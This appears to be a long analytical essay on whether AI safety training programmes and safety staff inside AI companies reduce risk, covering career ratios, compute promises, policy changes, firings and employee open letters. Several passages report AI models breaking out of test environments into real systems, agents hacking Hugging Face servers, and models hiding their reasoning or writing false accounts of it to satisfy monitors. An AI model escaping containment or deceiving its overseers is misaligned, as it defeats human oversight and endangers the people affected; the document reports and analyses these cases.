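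MATS said in 2024 that it was separately tracing where each person ended up, mostly from public information. The eight-to-one figure probably comes from that work. If so, it is more trustworthy than the survey, because public career records don't depend on people choosing to reply. But Kidd did not explain in the comment how MATS sorts the jobs, and an engineer who makes a model follow instructions better could be counted in either category.

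Someone reviewed the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and got a figure in between. About 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the explicit safety teams. The count was quick, relied partly on AI tools and partly on subjective judgement, and left out capabilities work at smaller companies.

### The break-even sum

Whether eight to one is a good ratio depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good a safety researcher does. In 2023, MATS held that one more median participant working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy progress left to make. In a 2026 comment, Kidd said the number was probably closer to 100, though 10 wasn't crazy, but gave no reason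 for the change.

Let *k* be the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher offsets. For every nine alumni working in safety or capabilities, eight work in safety and one in capabilities. The eight offset 8*k* capabilities researchers, so the balance is 8*k* − 1, which is positive whenever *k* is more than an eighth. At Kidd's older values of 5 to 10, the balance is between +39 and +79, and at the newer value of 100 it is +799. Even if seven of the eight safety researchers achieved nothing, the programme would have a positive balance as long as the eighth offset more than one capabilities researcher.

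The threshold is so low that it hardly matters whether the figure is 1.4% or 10%. If *k* is close to Kidd's estimate, a programme could send half its alumni into capabilities and still do good. A commenter on Bergal's post illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

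On this view, *k* is about 10 because safety is a tenth the size of capabilities, so each newcomer enlarges it by ten times as large a percentage. But this assumes that a given percentage growth in safety makes up for the same percentage growth in capabilities, whatever work the newcomers do. It also relies on job titles, which critics don't trust.

Kidd is not so confident about the job titles either. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". Kidd's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers meant it as a way to steer models, but it also made models useful enough for ChatGPT to become popular, which brought in more money for building stronger ones. Kidd was "50-50" on whether that research had been unnecessarily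 helpful to capabilities, and suspected that someone else would soon have done it anyway. Kidd could imagine safety research having no effect on capabilities only in a sealed laboratory with huge resources and a perfectly loyal staff.

A reply to the commenter with the invented numbers made a related objection. Some alignment methods work on today's models but will fail on much stronger ones. If these methods speed up capabilities in the meantime, the people developing them should be counted as working on capabilities, even if their official job is alignment. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this but thought such work might well be mostly harmful.

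Suppose four of the eight safety researchers do work like this, and each does as much harm as the one openly working on capabilities. The other four must then offset five capabilities researchers, or more than 1.25 each. That is ten times the original threshold, though still far below Kidd's estimates. If *all* the safety roles do slightly more harm than good, the programme does net harm whatever the ratio, and sending more people into safety makes things worse. Remmelt's argument about safety-washing would imply this for jobs inside the companies, though not necessarily for jobs at a government institute.

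The sum also leaves out what people would have done without the programme. MATS argued in 2023 that most participants would have worked in AI anyway, since the median participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. In that case, an alumnus on a capabilities team may not be an extra capabilities researcher. But some participants would also have worked on alignment anyway. In answers to a MATS question that allowed more than one response, 24% of participants in the winter 2023–24 programme said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment.

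For example, a programme might have 100 alumni, with 80 working in safety and 10 in capabilities. If 70 would have worked in safety and 5 in capabilities without the programme, it added ten people to safety and five to capabilities, which raises the threshold for *k* from an eighth to a half. With other invented numbers, the programme could just as easily have moved people out of capabilities. We can't tell from the published career data which case is closer to the truth, because the data only show where people went, not where they would have gone without the programme.

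### Whether field-building created the AI companies

All these sums weight alumni roughly equally, although a founder can have a much larger effect than other alumni. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted, loosely speaking, from earlier efforts to get people to work on existential risk. The commenter wrote that field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if those companies are counted, but wasn't sure that they should be.

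Habryka found this conclusion plausible but not obvious. Anyone who traces the costs that far back should do the same with the benefits. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and trying to solve the problem. It is one of the few places people can look for ideas when they wonder what to do about AI. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm the companies did by speeding things up.

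Bergal gave a similar reply. Without the movement, powerful AI might have come somewhat later, but Bergal doubted that society would have used much of the extra time well, since it would have been facing the risks "more blindly". Bergal also expects future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones may have done, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons. Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off potential allies or giving power to the wrong people, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor who committed fraud.

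The point about future programmes is more convincing, because one more engineer makes little difference to an industry this large, while a few founders could make a great deal of difference to a small one. The historical question is much harder, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement. Almost all the value Habryka puts on the positive side is indirect, since a reputation for having worried early and for honest motives doesn't require that the research solved anything.

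A rare founder can outweigh hundreds of ordinary careers. If one alumnus starts a company that adds 1,000 capabilities researchers who would otherwise have done harmless work, offsetting them takes 200 safety researchers when *k* is 5, or ten when *k* is 100. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Most of these will probably stay small, and some, like Apollo Research, test the big companies' models. But a survey of a few dozen people would very likely miss the one who starts a company like Anthropic, and even if it included them, they might at first be counted as a success.

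Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the best short test is where it sends people. Bad programmes mostly send people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI or to become powerful themselves, while good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand accurately what is going on. By this test, an alumnus who joins a safety team at a frontier AI company could well count against the programme.

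## Case histories: safety staff inside AI companies

An alumnus who joins a company's safety team may do a lot of good or none, depending on what a few worried employees can get the company to do. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a hard case in which an AI company is in a great rush. Its leaders sometimes talk about the risks of AI but don't take misalignment seriously, and only ten employees do.

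### Ten people and a small budget

The ten have some freedom because the company works like a start-up, where people who want to do something mostly just do it. They have very little political capital, though. At best, they can make firing them more trouble for the company than letting them carry on. Whatever they propose therefore has to take few resources, and the company will drop any measure that makes someone else's job harder. They can do complicated work if it stays inside the team. Worried people at other organisations, who will probably outnumber the ten, can help by producing research that the ten can use straight away. Shlegeris thought ten such people were much better than none and could reduce the risk substantially if they were really thoughtful.

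Shlegeris sometimes pictured the ten with 3% of the company's computing power, which some commenters thought too generous. If the company has 1,000 researchers, ten of them make up 1%. The commenter who argued for the higher figure expected the ten to get more than their share, because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use the company's own models, would look reasonable even to colleagues who weren't worried. Rohin Shah also started from 1% but adjusted it down, because the ten would not need much computing power and the company would presumably value their projects less than everyone else's, or other researchers would already be doing them. Shah estimated about 0.3%, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but thought a team could still do useful safety work with that.

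Shah objected more strongly to the idea that the ten could help without getting in anyone's way. Shah argued that almost nothing useful meets that condition, because in a company of more than 1,000 people even finding out what another team is doing means bothering somebody. The one likely exception Shah allowed was software that checks the company's internal use of AI after the fact. It would burden people only a little, and the company might welcome it if the same analysis also produced information the company wanted. One commenter suggested in reply that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Another feared that a company would come to see people who worry about misalignment as troublemakers and stop hiring them.

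Shah also doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would achieve much, although a well-chosen ten might. Someone replied, agreeing that some of the ten would need a level of hustle and political savvy that is unusual, though not unknown, among AI safety people.

These are political skills more than scientific ones. The ten need enough technical judgement to pick measures that work, but they also need to know who controls the release schedule, when to give way, and how to present a safety check as good for the product. The field doesn't select much for political skill. MATS gave soft skills 15% of the score when it chose researchers for summer 2026. Hiring more people can partly make up for this. If one safety researcher in ten has the political skill (an invented figure), a random group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one who does, and a group of 30 has a 96% chance.

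### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, formed to find ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs.

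For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said that it never got close to that share. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused when the team asked for extra capacity between the quarterly budgets. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

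Shlegeris's 3% looks optimistic next to that figure. He imagined ten people getting that share without a co-founder in charge or a public promise behind them. This team had both, and about 25 people, but got less.

The promise was so vague that OpenAI could say it never broke it. Kahn's source said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If it meant 5% a year of the computing that OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company then tripled its computing, the team's share would be less than 2% of the new total. OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping the commitment. The original announcement did dedicate the computing to aligning superintelligence and said that many teams would contribute, but most people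 understood this as a promise to the team that the announcement introduced.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for more computing power. Another source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If that is right, even Sutskever, a co-founder then in good favour, couldn't get the team what it needed. Nobody told Kahn that the leaders had turned the team down because its research was bad.

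### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who followed, including another co-founder, John Schulman. That October, Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months to August. The same article said that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched that May.

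When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described an approach with much more testing of models under development and less theory about making future ones safe. The Superalignment team had not asked for this, and it is hard to find a safety decision at OpenAI that the resignations clearly changed.

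Safety staff did help to change the terms on which people leave OpenAI. The company had made departing employees agree never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed, or else lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI began rewriting the paperwork and later confirmed that it would not cancel anyone's shares. The change came within days of the report, so the cause is fairly clear, although the pressure came from a journalist and departing employees at least as much as from staff who stayed. The change made it less risky for everyone who left afterwards to speak up, and it did not depend on anyone having done good research.

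After leaving OpenAI, Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company. The total number of alignment researchers stayed about the same, but some had moved from OpenAI, which had become short of them, to Anthropic, which had plenty. If extra insiders matter less the more of them a company already has, this was a loss overall. Leike seems to have seen the problem. Goldman (2024) quoted a farewell message in which he told the remaining employees, "I am counting on you," and urged them to bring about the cultural change that OpenAI needed.

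### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A written rule can help safety staff who are bad at office politics. If the policy requires the company to stop when a model passes some test and the safeguards are not ready, an employee only has to show that both conditions are met.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 the company released a third version without that unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments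 relating to competitors' actions.

The company's reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by Firstpost that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and he saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors pressed ahead. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. But thezvi also gave it credit for breaking the commitment openly now rather than silently later.

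Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safety staff supported the change. If they opposed it, the company with the most safety researchers in McAleese's count, 40 to OpenAI's 15, overruled them on its best-known safeguard. If they supported it, they may have had plenty of influence and used it in favour of less binding rules, perhaps because they thought a careful company should stay at the frontier. Neither possibility is good evidence that more safety staff make a company more cautious. Kaplan's reason also concerns what other companies do, which staff in one company can't fix. Without the rule, safety staff have to win an argument each time, so political skill matters more.

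### Decisions that staff changed

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, but let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had found that the model was extremely good at breaking into software. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Mythos Preview had found thousands of bugs in operating systems, browsers and other common programs, with 99% of them still unfixed, and was far better than earlier models at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, called it the company's most capable to date. About two months later Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its June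 announcement explained that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

The staff very probably made a difference, since the decision rested on what they found. But executives could have released the model anyway, and holding it back also advertised how powerful it was. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

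The company acted on the team's findings, so the benefit came from the team's output and is not an example of indirect value in the strict sense. It also depended on the tests being sound. An equally concerned red team with sloppy tests might have let the model through, or held back a harmless one.

The other examples are weaker. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security. This delayed training rather than a release, and the company did not say who asked for it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations after their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). A company would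 probably have paused after an incident like that regardless of who was on its safety team.

Executives can also bypass safety staff. OpenAI had an internal safety board to review new models before release. In a 2026 lawsuit hearing between Elon Musk and OpenAI, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely said its lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If her account is accurate, the check depended on a senior person who didn't take Altman's word for it.

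The best-documented victory for staff pressure at OpenAI was over a political donation rather than a model release. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund aligned with the AI industry. In the autumn of 2026 he told staff that there were no plans to give it another $25 million, and called the affair "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages and credited employees with the reversal. The two explanations are compatible, since colleagues' anger would be a large part of what made a donation distracting. But the pressure came from employees in general, not only from safety staff.

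OpenAI's staff and former staff got their way on the donation and the exit agreements, where the company gave up little. The safety team lost on computing power, where giving way would have slowed the company's other work. Anthropic's pause commitment, which could have required an even larger sacrifice, is no longer in force. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic presumably gave up some revenue, though only for about two months. The sample is tiny, but it is consistent with Shlegeris's condition that whatever the ten propose must require little sacrifice from the company.

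### The doubts of November 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each seemed to have many more than ten worried employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that tests had shown them to be difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. They also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

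Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the companies would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that its responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Mills's account does not show that OpenAI adopted the requirements because of staff pressure, and "could slow" is a weak promise. The sources were anonymous, and employees who talk to reporters are not a random sample.

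Even so, the report suggests that neither company is short of worried people. In September Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. If hundreds of employees already share this fear and executives still go ahead, another dozen will probably not change much, unless they can persuade executives or have some formal power to stop a project. They might be more valuable if the companies do keep their strongest models to themselves, because employees will then be almost the only people who can see how those models behave.

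### Staying and leaving

Safety staff who keep losing arguments have to decide whether to stay. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris wrote that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, although it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because so many others would try to put reasonable safety measures in place.

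One commenter had talked to many people who had left leading AI companies because they found them insufficiently cautious. Most had not resigned in protest, and most had not directly criticised their employer afterwards. They had found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Another commenter counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk fairly strongly when announcing their departure. The two accounts are compatible, because a count of public statements leaves out people who leave quietly.

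A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion said that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but that bad safety policies had not. By this person's account, many of the policies that safety staff had pushed for, including the former employee's own proposals, were mostly for show, useful as a signal that the company was willing to make sacrifices. This complicates all the cases above, because an insider who gets such a policy adopted has shown influence without making anyone much safer. Insiders need technical competence as well as political skill to ask for the right thing. The former employee most wanted better security, which is quite an ordinary policy.

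One commenter argued that the resignations should make outsiders less hopeful about the safety staff who remain, because the people who quit knew their company and had a good idea of their chances of changing it. The commenter also noted that someone leaving because of poor performance has good reason to say it was about safety.

Resigning from an AI company can draw public and political attention that staying can't. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Huamani, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with them. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat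 who wanted Congress to act urgently. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one piece of legislation.

Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, which is capabilities work rather than alignment research. Coxon's resignation became the most widely read in the field's history, and its force came from Coxon's experience inside the companies. The timing must have helped, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had hacked other systems, and a bill backed by some senators has not yet passed. A few weeks later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports Robinson's argument in The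 Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Each person can resign only once, and the twentieth such warning will probably attract less attention than the first few.

Safety staff who want to stay at a company may also be fired. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni both dealt often with people outside the company. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

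OpenAI said that it had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company was no more specific. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three wrote that they had worked within their mandates and that OpenAI had been making up the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also said that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, which the IT department had failed to disconnect, and had told the executive within minutes. They asked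 OpenAI to honour its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company and to set out clearly how employees may deal with outside safety groups. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three say that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, but they aren't neutral. The episode does show a tension in Shlegeris's plan. His ten people are supposed to draw on help from outside the company, but contact with outsiders is where a safety researcher is most likely to get into trouble over confidentiality rules. Two of the three were fired despite having been lead authors on a well-known cross-industry paper about monitoring models' reasoning.

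On balance, staying looks better for someone with political skill at a company with few safety staff, at least until they lose an important argument or learn something the public ought to know. A gifted researcher who is bad at office politics gives up much less by leaving, since they can often continue their research elsewhere.

### What outsiders can see

All these cases come from a distorted record, because a safety team's failures are more likely to become public than its successes. If a team argues for a change ten times in a year, wins six times and loses four, and one of its members then resigns in public, the newspapers will report one failure. The staff who won have signed confidentiality agreements and need their colleagues' goodwill, and the manager they persuaded may want sole credit for the change. When a launch slips by three weeks because a tester found a problem, outsiders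 can't tell it from any other late launch.

The distortion doesn't always favour failures, however. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements kept many failures out of the news too, and companies like to publicise careful decisions that make them look good, especially a decision to withhold a model because it is too dangerous. The successes that stay hidden are probably small and dull, such as an extra week of tests or a safeguard that someone would otherwise have switched off. Ten people with little political capital could hope for exactly this kind of success, so the public record may be least informative about the scenario Shlegeris had in mind.

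It is hard to isolate the effect of safety staff by comparing companies. Anthropic has more safety staff than OpenAI and held back Mythos Preview, while OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and said they wanted to put safety first. Their beliefs could explain both why Anthropic hired so many safety researchers and why it held back a model. Researchers also choose their employers. Leike and Schulman added to Anthropic's safety staff because they thought it was the better place for such work. Comparing OpenAI before and after 2024 has a similar problem, since its board changed and its business grew rapidly while the safety staff were leaving.

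A better test would be a company whose safety team grew or shrank for a reason unrelated to the company's attitude to risk, such as a change in visa rules, but nobody seems to have found one.

### Whether Anthropic's safety staff lent it cover

Critics of Anthropic argue that its reputation for safety has helped it advance AI capabilities. Several of its founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, which helped to start the race in large language models. Because they were known as safety people, careers advisers recommended the new company to engineers, and wealthy allies invested in it. The critics say dozens of people now do capabilities work there who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This version of the safety-washing argument doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to be insincere. Anthropic has since dropped the pause commitment that had helped to reassure people.

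One reply is that critics should separate whether Anthropic's people care about humanity's survival from whether the company's work makes it more likely, since they could care a great deal and still be doing harm. Defenders add that if Anthropic had never existed, the same investors would have paid the same sort of researchers at other companies, which would have lobbied harder against regulation. The critics answer that the race was not inevitable. They say Google and most investors held back from spending huge sums on language models until ChatGPT appeared, so the people who did the early work brought the race forward by years.

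A different defence compares percentage growth in spending. Suppose the world spends $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, and a company adds $1 billion to each. Safety spending would rise elevenfold, and capabilities spending would rise by 0.5%. Like the similar defence of MATS, this assumes that percentage growth is what matters. It also leaves out any spending by rivals trying to keep up.

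Critics said that Anthropic had lobbied against making policies like its own compulsory and had given only lukewarm support to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. An employee of an AI company replied that writing the detailed ideas of 2023 into law would have been a serious mistake, but that a more general requirement was a good idea. This employee and many others at AI companies had publicly supported the bill on their own behalf.

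The claim about recruitment is the most convincing part of the critics' case. An idealistic engineer who reads alignment papers and is choosing between job offers can tell, at least roughly, a first-rate safety team from a mediocre one, although, as Cotton-Barratt points out, investors and regulators can't. So a safety team that does excellent research may attract more talented people to the rest of the company than a poor one would, and many of those recruits will work on making its models more powerful.

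## Public letters: researchers and employees as a constituency for caution

An engineer who joined a company because of its safety team, and who now helps make its models more powerful, can still press the company to be careful, usually by signing a letter with colleagues. Signing takes a few minutes and requires no research, so letters are a fairly good test of whether a workforce can help through size alone.

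### Where employees' leverage comes from

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and technology staff. Belfield explained their successes with two ideas, epistemic communities and the bargaining power of workers. An epistemic community, a term from political science, is a network of experts who share values and a view of how something works, and whom governments consult when they are unsure what to do. Belfield thought the campaigns had succeeded so far because AI researchers shared a coherent culture and because companies wanted to hire far more of them than they could find.

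In the best-known campaign of that period, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

Let *C* be a company's loss from giving in, *L* its loss if the signers quit, and *p* the chance that they would quit. The company does better to give in when *p* × *L* is larger than *C*. At Google, *C* was small because one drone contract mattered little to a company of that size, while *L* included the loss of researchers whom rivals were eager to hire.

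Employees also have leverage that doesn't depend on quitting, because they know things that outsiders don't. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to account. According to The Hill, six of the 13 signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, and they asked for an end to agreements that forbid criticism about risk. A single person can use this leverage, as Coxon did by resigning.

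The public also tends to believe people who warn about their own product, since they seem to have something to lose by doing so. Their warnings are less convincing if they could help their employer.

| Letter | Signers | Share of staff | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | about 4,000 | about 5% | Give up a Pentagon contract |
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | over 700 | over 90% | Board to resign, Altman to return |
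| Current and former staff of three companies, June 2024 | 13 | far below 1% | Freedom to criticise companies over risk |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | over 200, later hundreds more | well below 1% | Limits on military uses of AI |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 at launch | about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, at most 2% at Google | Government help to build ways of slowing AI |

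### The revolt that brought Altman back

Employees used their leverage most effectively in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff used it against the board responsible for restraining the company. The board removed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board to reinstate him and resign. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed too. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

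The board had almost no choice. Microsoft's offer made *p* high because employees could leave without risking unemployment or losing their colleagues. *L* was practically the whole company, so the directors would have kept their seats but had almost no staff left.

Employees had reasons to sign the letter that were unrelated to safety, so it should not be read as a vote against safety. The board had explained itself badly, and its stated complaint was about honesty, not a dangerous model. Employees also expected to sell shares at a high price, and the crisis put that at risk. Once most of a company has signed, the few who haven't become conspicuous, so the last hundred signatures are weaker evidence of people's opinions than the first hundred. Still, the staff removed the directors who had just shown they were willing to overrule the chief executive. The employees had power because they were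 numerous and their skills were scarce, and they could have used it just as effectively for almost any demand they agreed on.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest letter in which AI company staff asked for caution, appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that society might need the option to gain time, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

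The signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some headlines left out this distinction, including that of a CNN story carried by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

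*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a file named after the letter, contains the list of signatories, copied on launch day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta, and the other 18 at smaller companies and rivals such as Microsoft. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison.

These are small shares of the companies' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quoted a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the first evening's signatures by LinkedIn headcounts and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is too high as a share of Google, because Trask used a headcount of about 10,000, far below Google's total, while the signers included people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. The share among senior people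 was much higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Few signers can be identified as alignment researchers. On the launch-day list, 867 people gave their names, and about 31 of them (3.6%) had "alignment" or "safety" in their job title. Only 11 of the 31 had "alignment" (counting one "misalignment"). The other 20 include a recruiter, several product managers and people who moderate content. But most signers gave no team. Jan Leike put only "Anthropic", and Rohin Shah put only "Google". Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI fired about two months later, also signed without mentioning safety.

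The true number must therefore be much higher than 31, but it is very unlikely to be a majority. McAleese counted 85 full-time safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. If the real number in 2026 was four times that, and all of them signed on the first day, they would make up 30% of the signers. The other signers include software engineers, account executives, a labour economist and many people whose job is to make models more powerful. Coxon, then still working on pre-training at Anthropic, also signed.

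So a constituency for caution can be much larger than the alignment workforce. Alignment researchers may not be needed for it, or they may have spent years persuading the colleagues who signed. We can't tell which from the list, because it doesn't record who talked to whom. We would expect a list like this one if Derek Shiller's argument about capabilities researchers having lunch with worried colleagues is right, but also if everybody at these companies had spent the summer watching AI take over more of their own work.

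The public comments give some support to the second explanation. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the team's work every month and that this had significantly sped up progress. He could observe this without reading alignment research. Alignment researchers tended instead to explain why the extra time would be useful. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and will eventually hit problems that need more time.

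### How a letter gets a thousand signatures

The wording was vague, probably because a more specific text would have drawn fewer signatures. The Decoder pointed out that the signers disagreed with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good.

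Nate Soares went through the text clause by clause and called it progress, but "a far cry from real candor". Soares objected that the phrase "to realize AI's potential" presents AI as a good thing that needs some extra care, when it might kill everyone. Soares also thought that better security and oversight, two of the things the signers wanted time for, would not contain a self-improving superintelligence. Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control.

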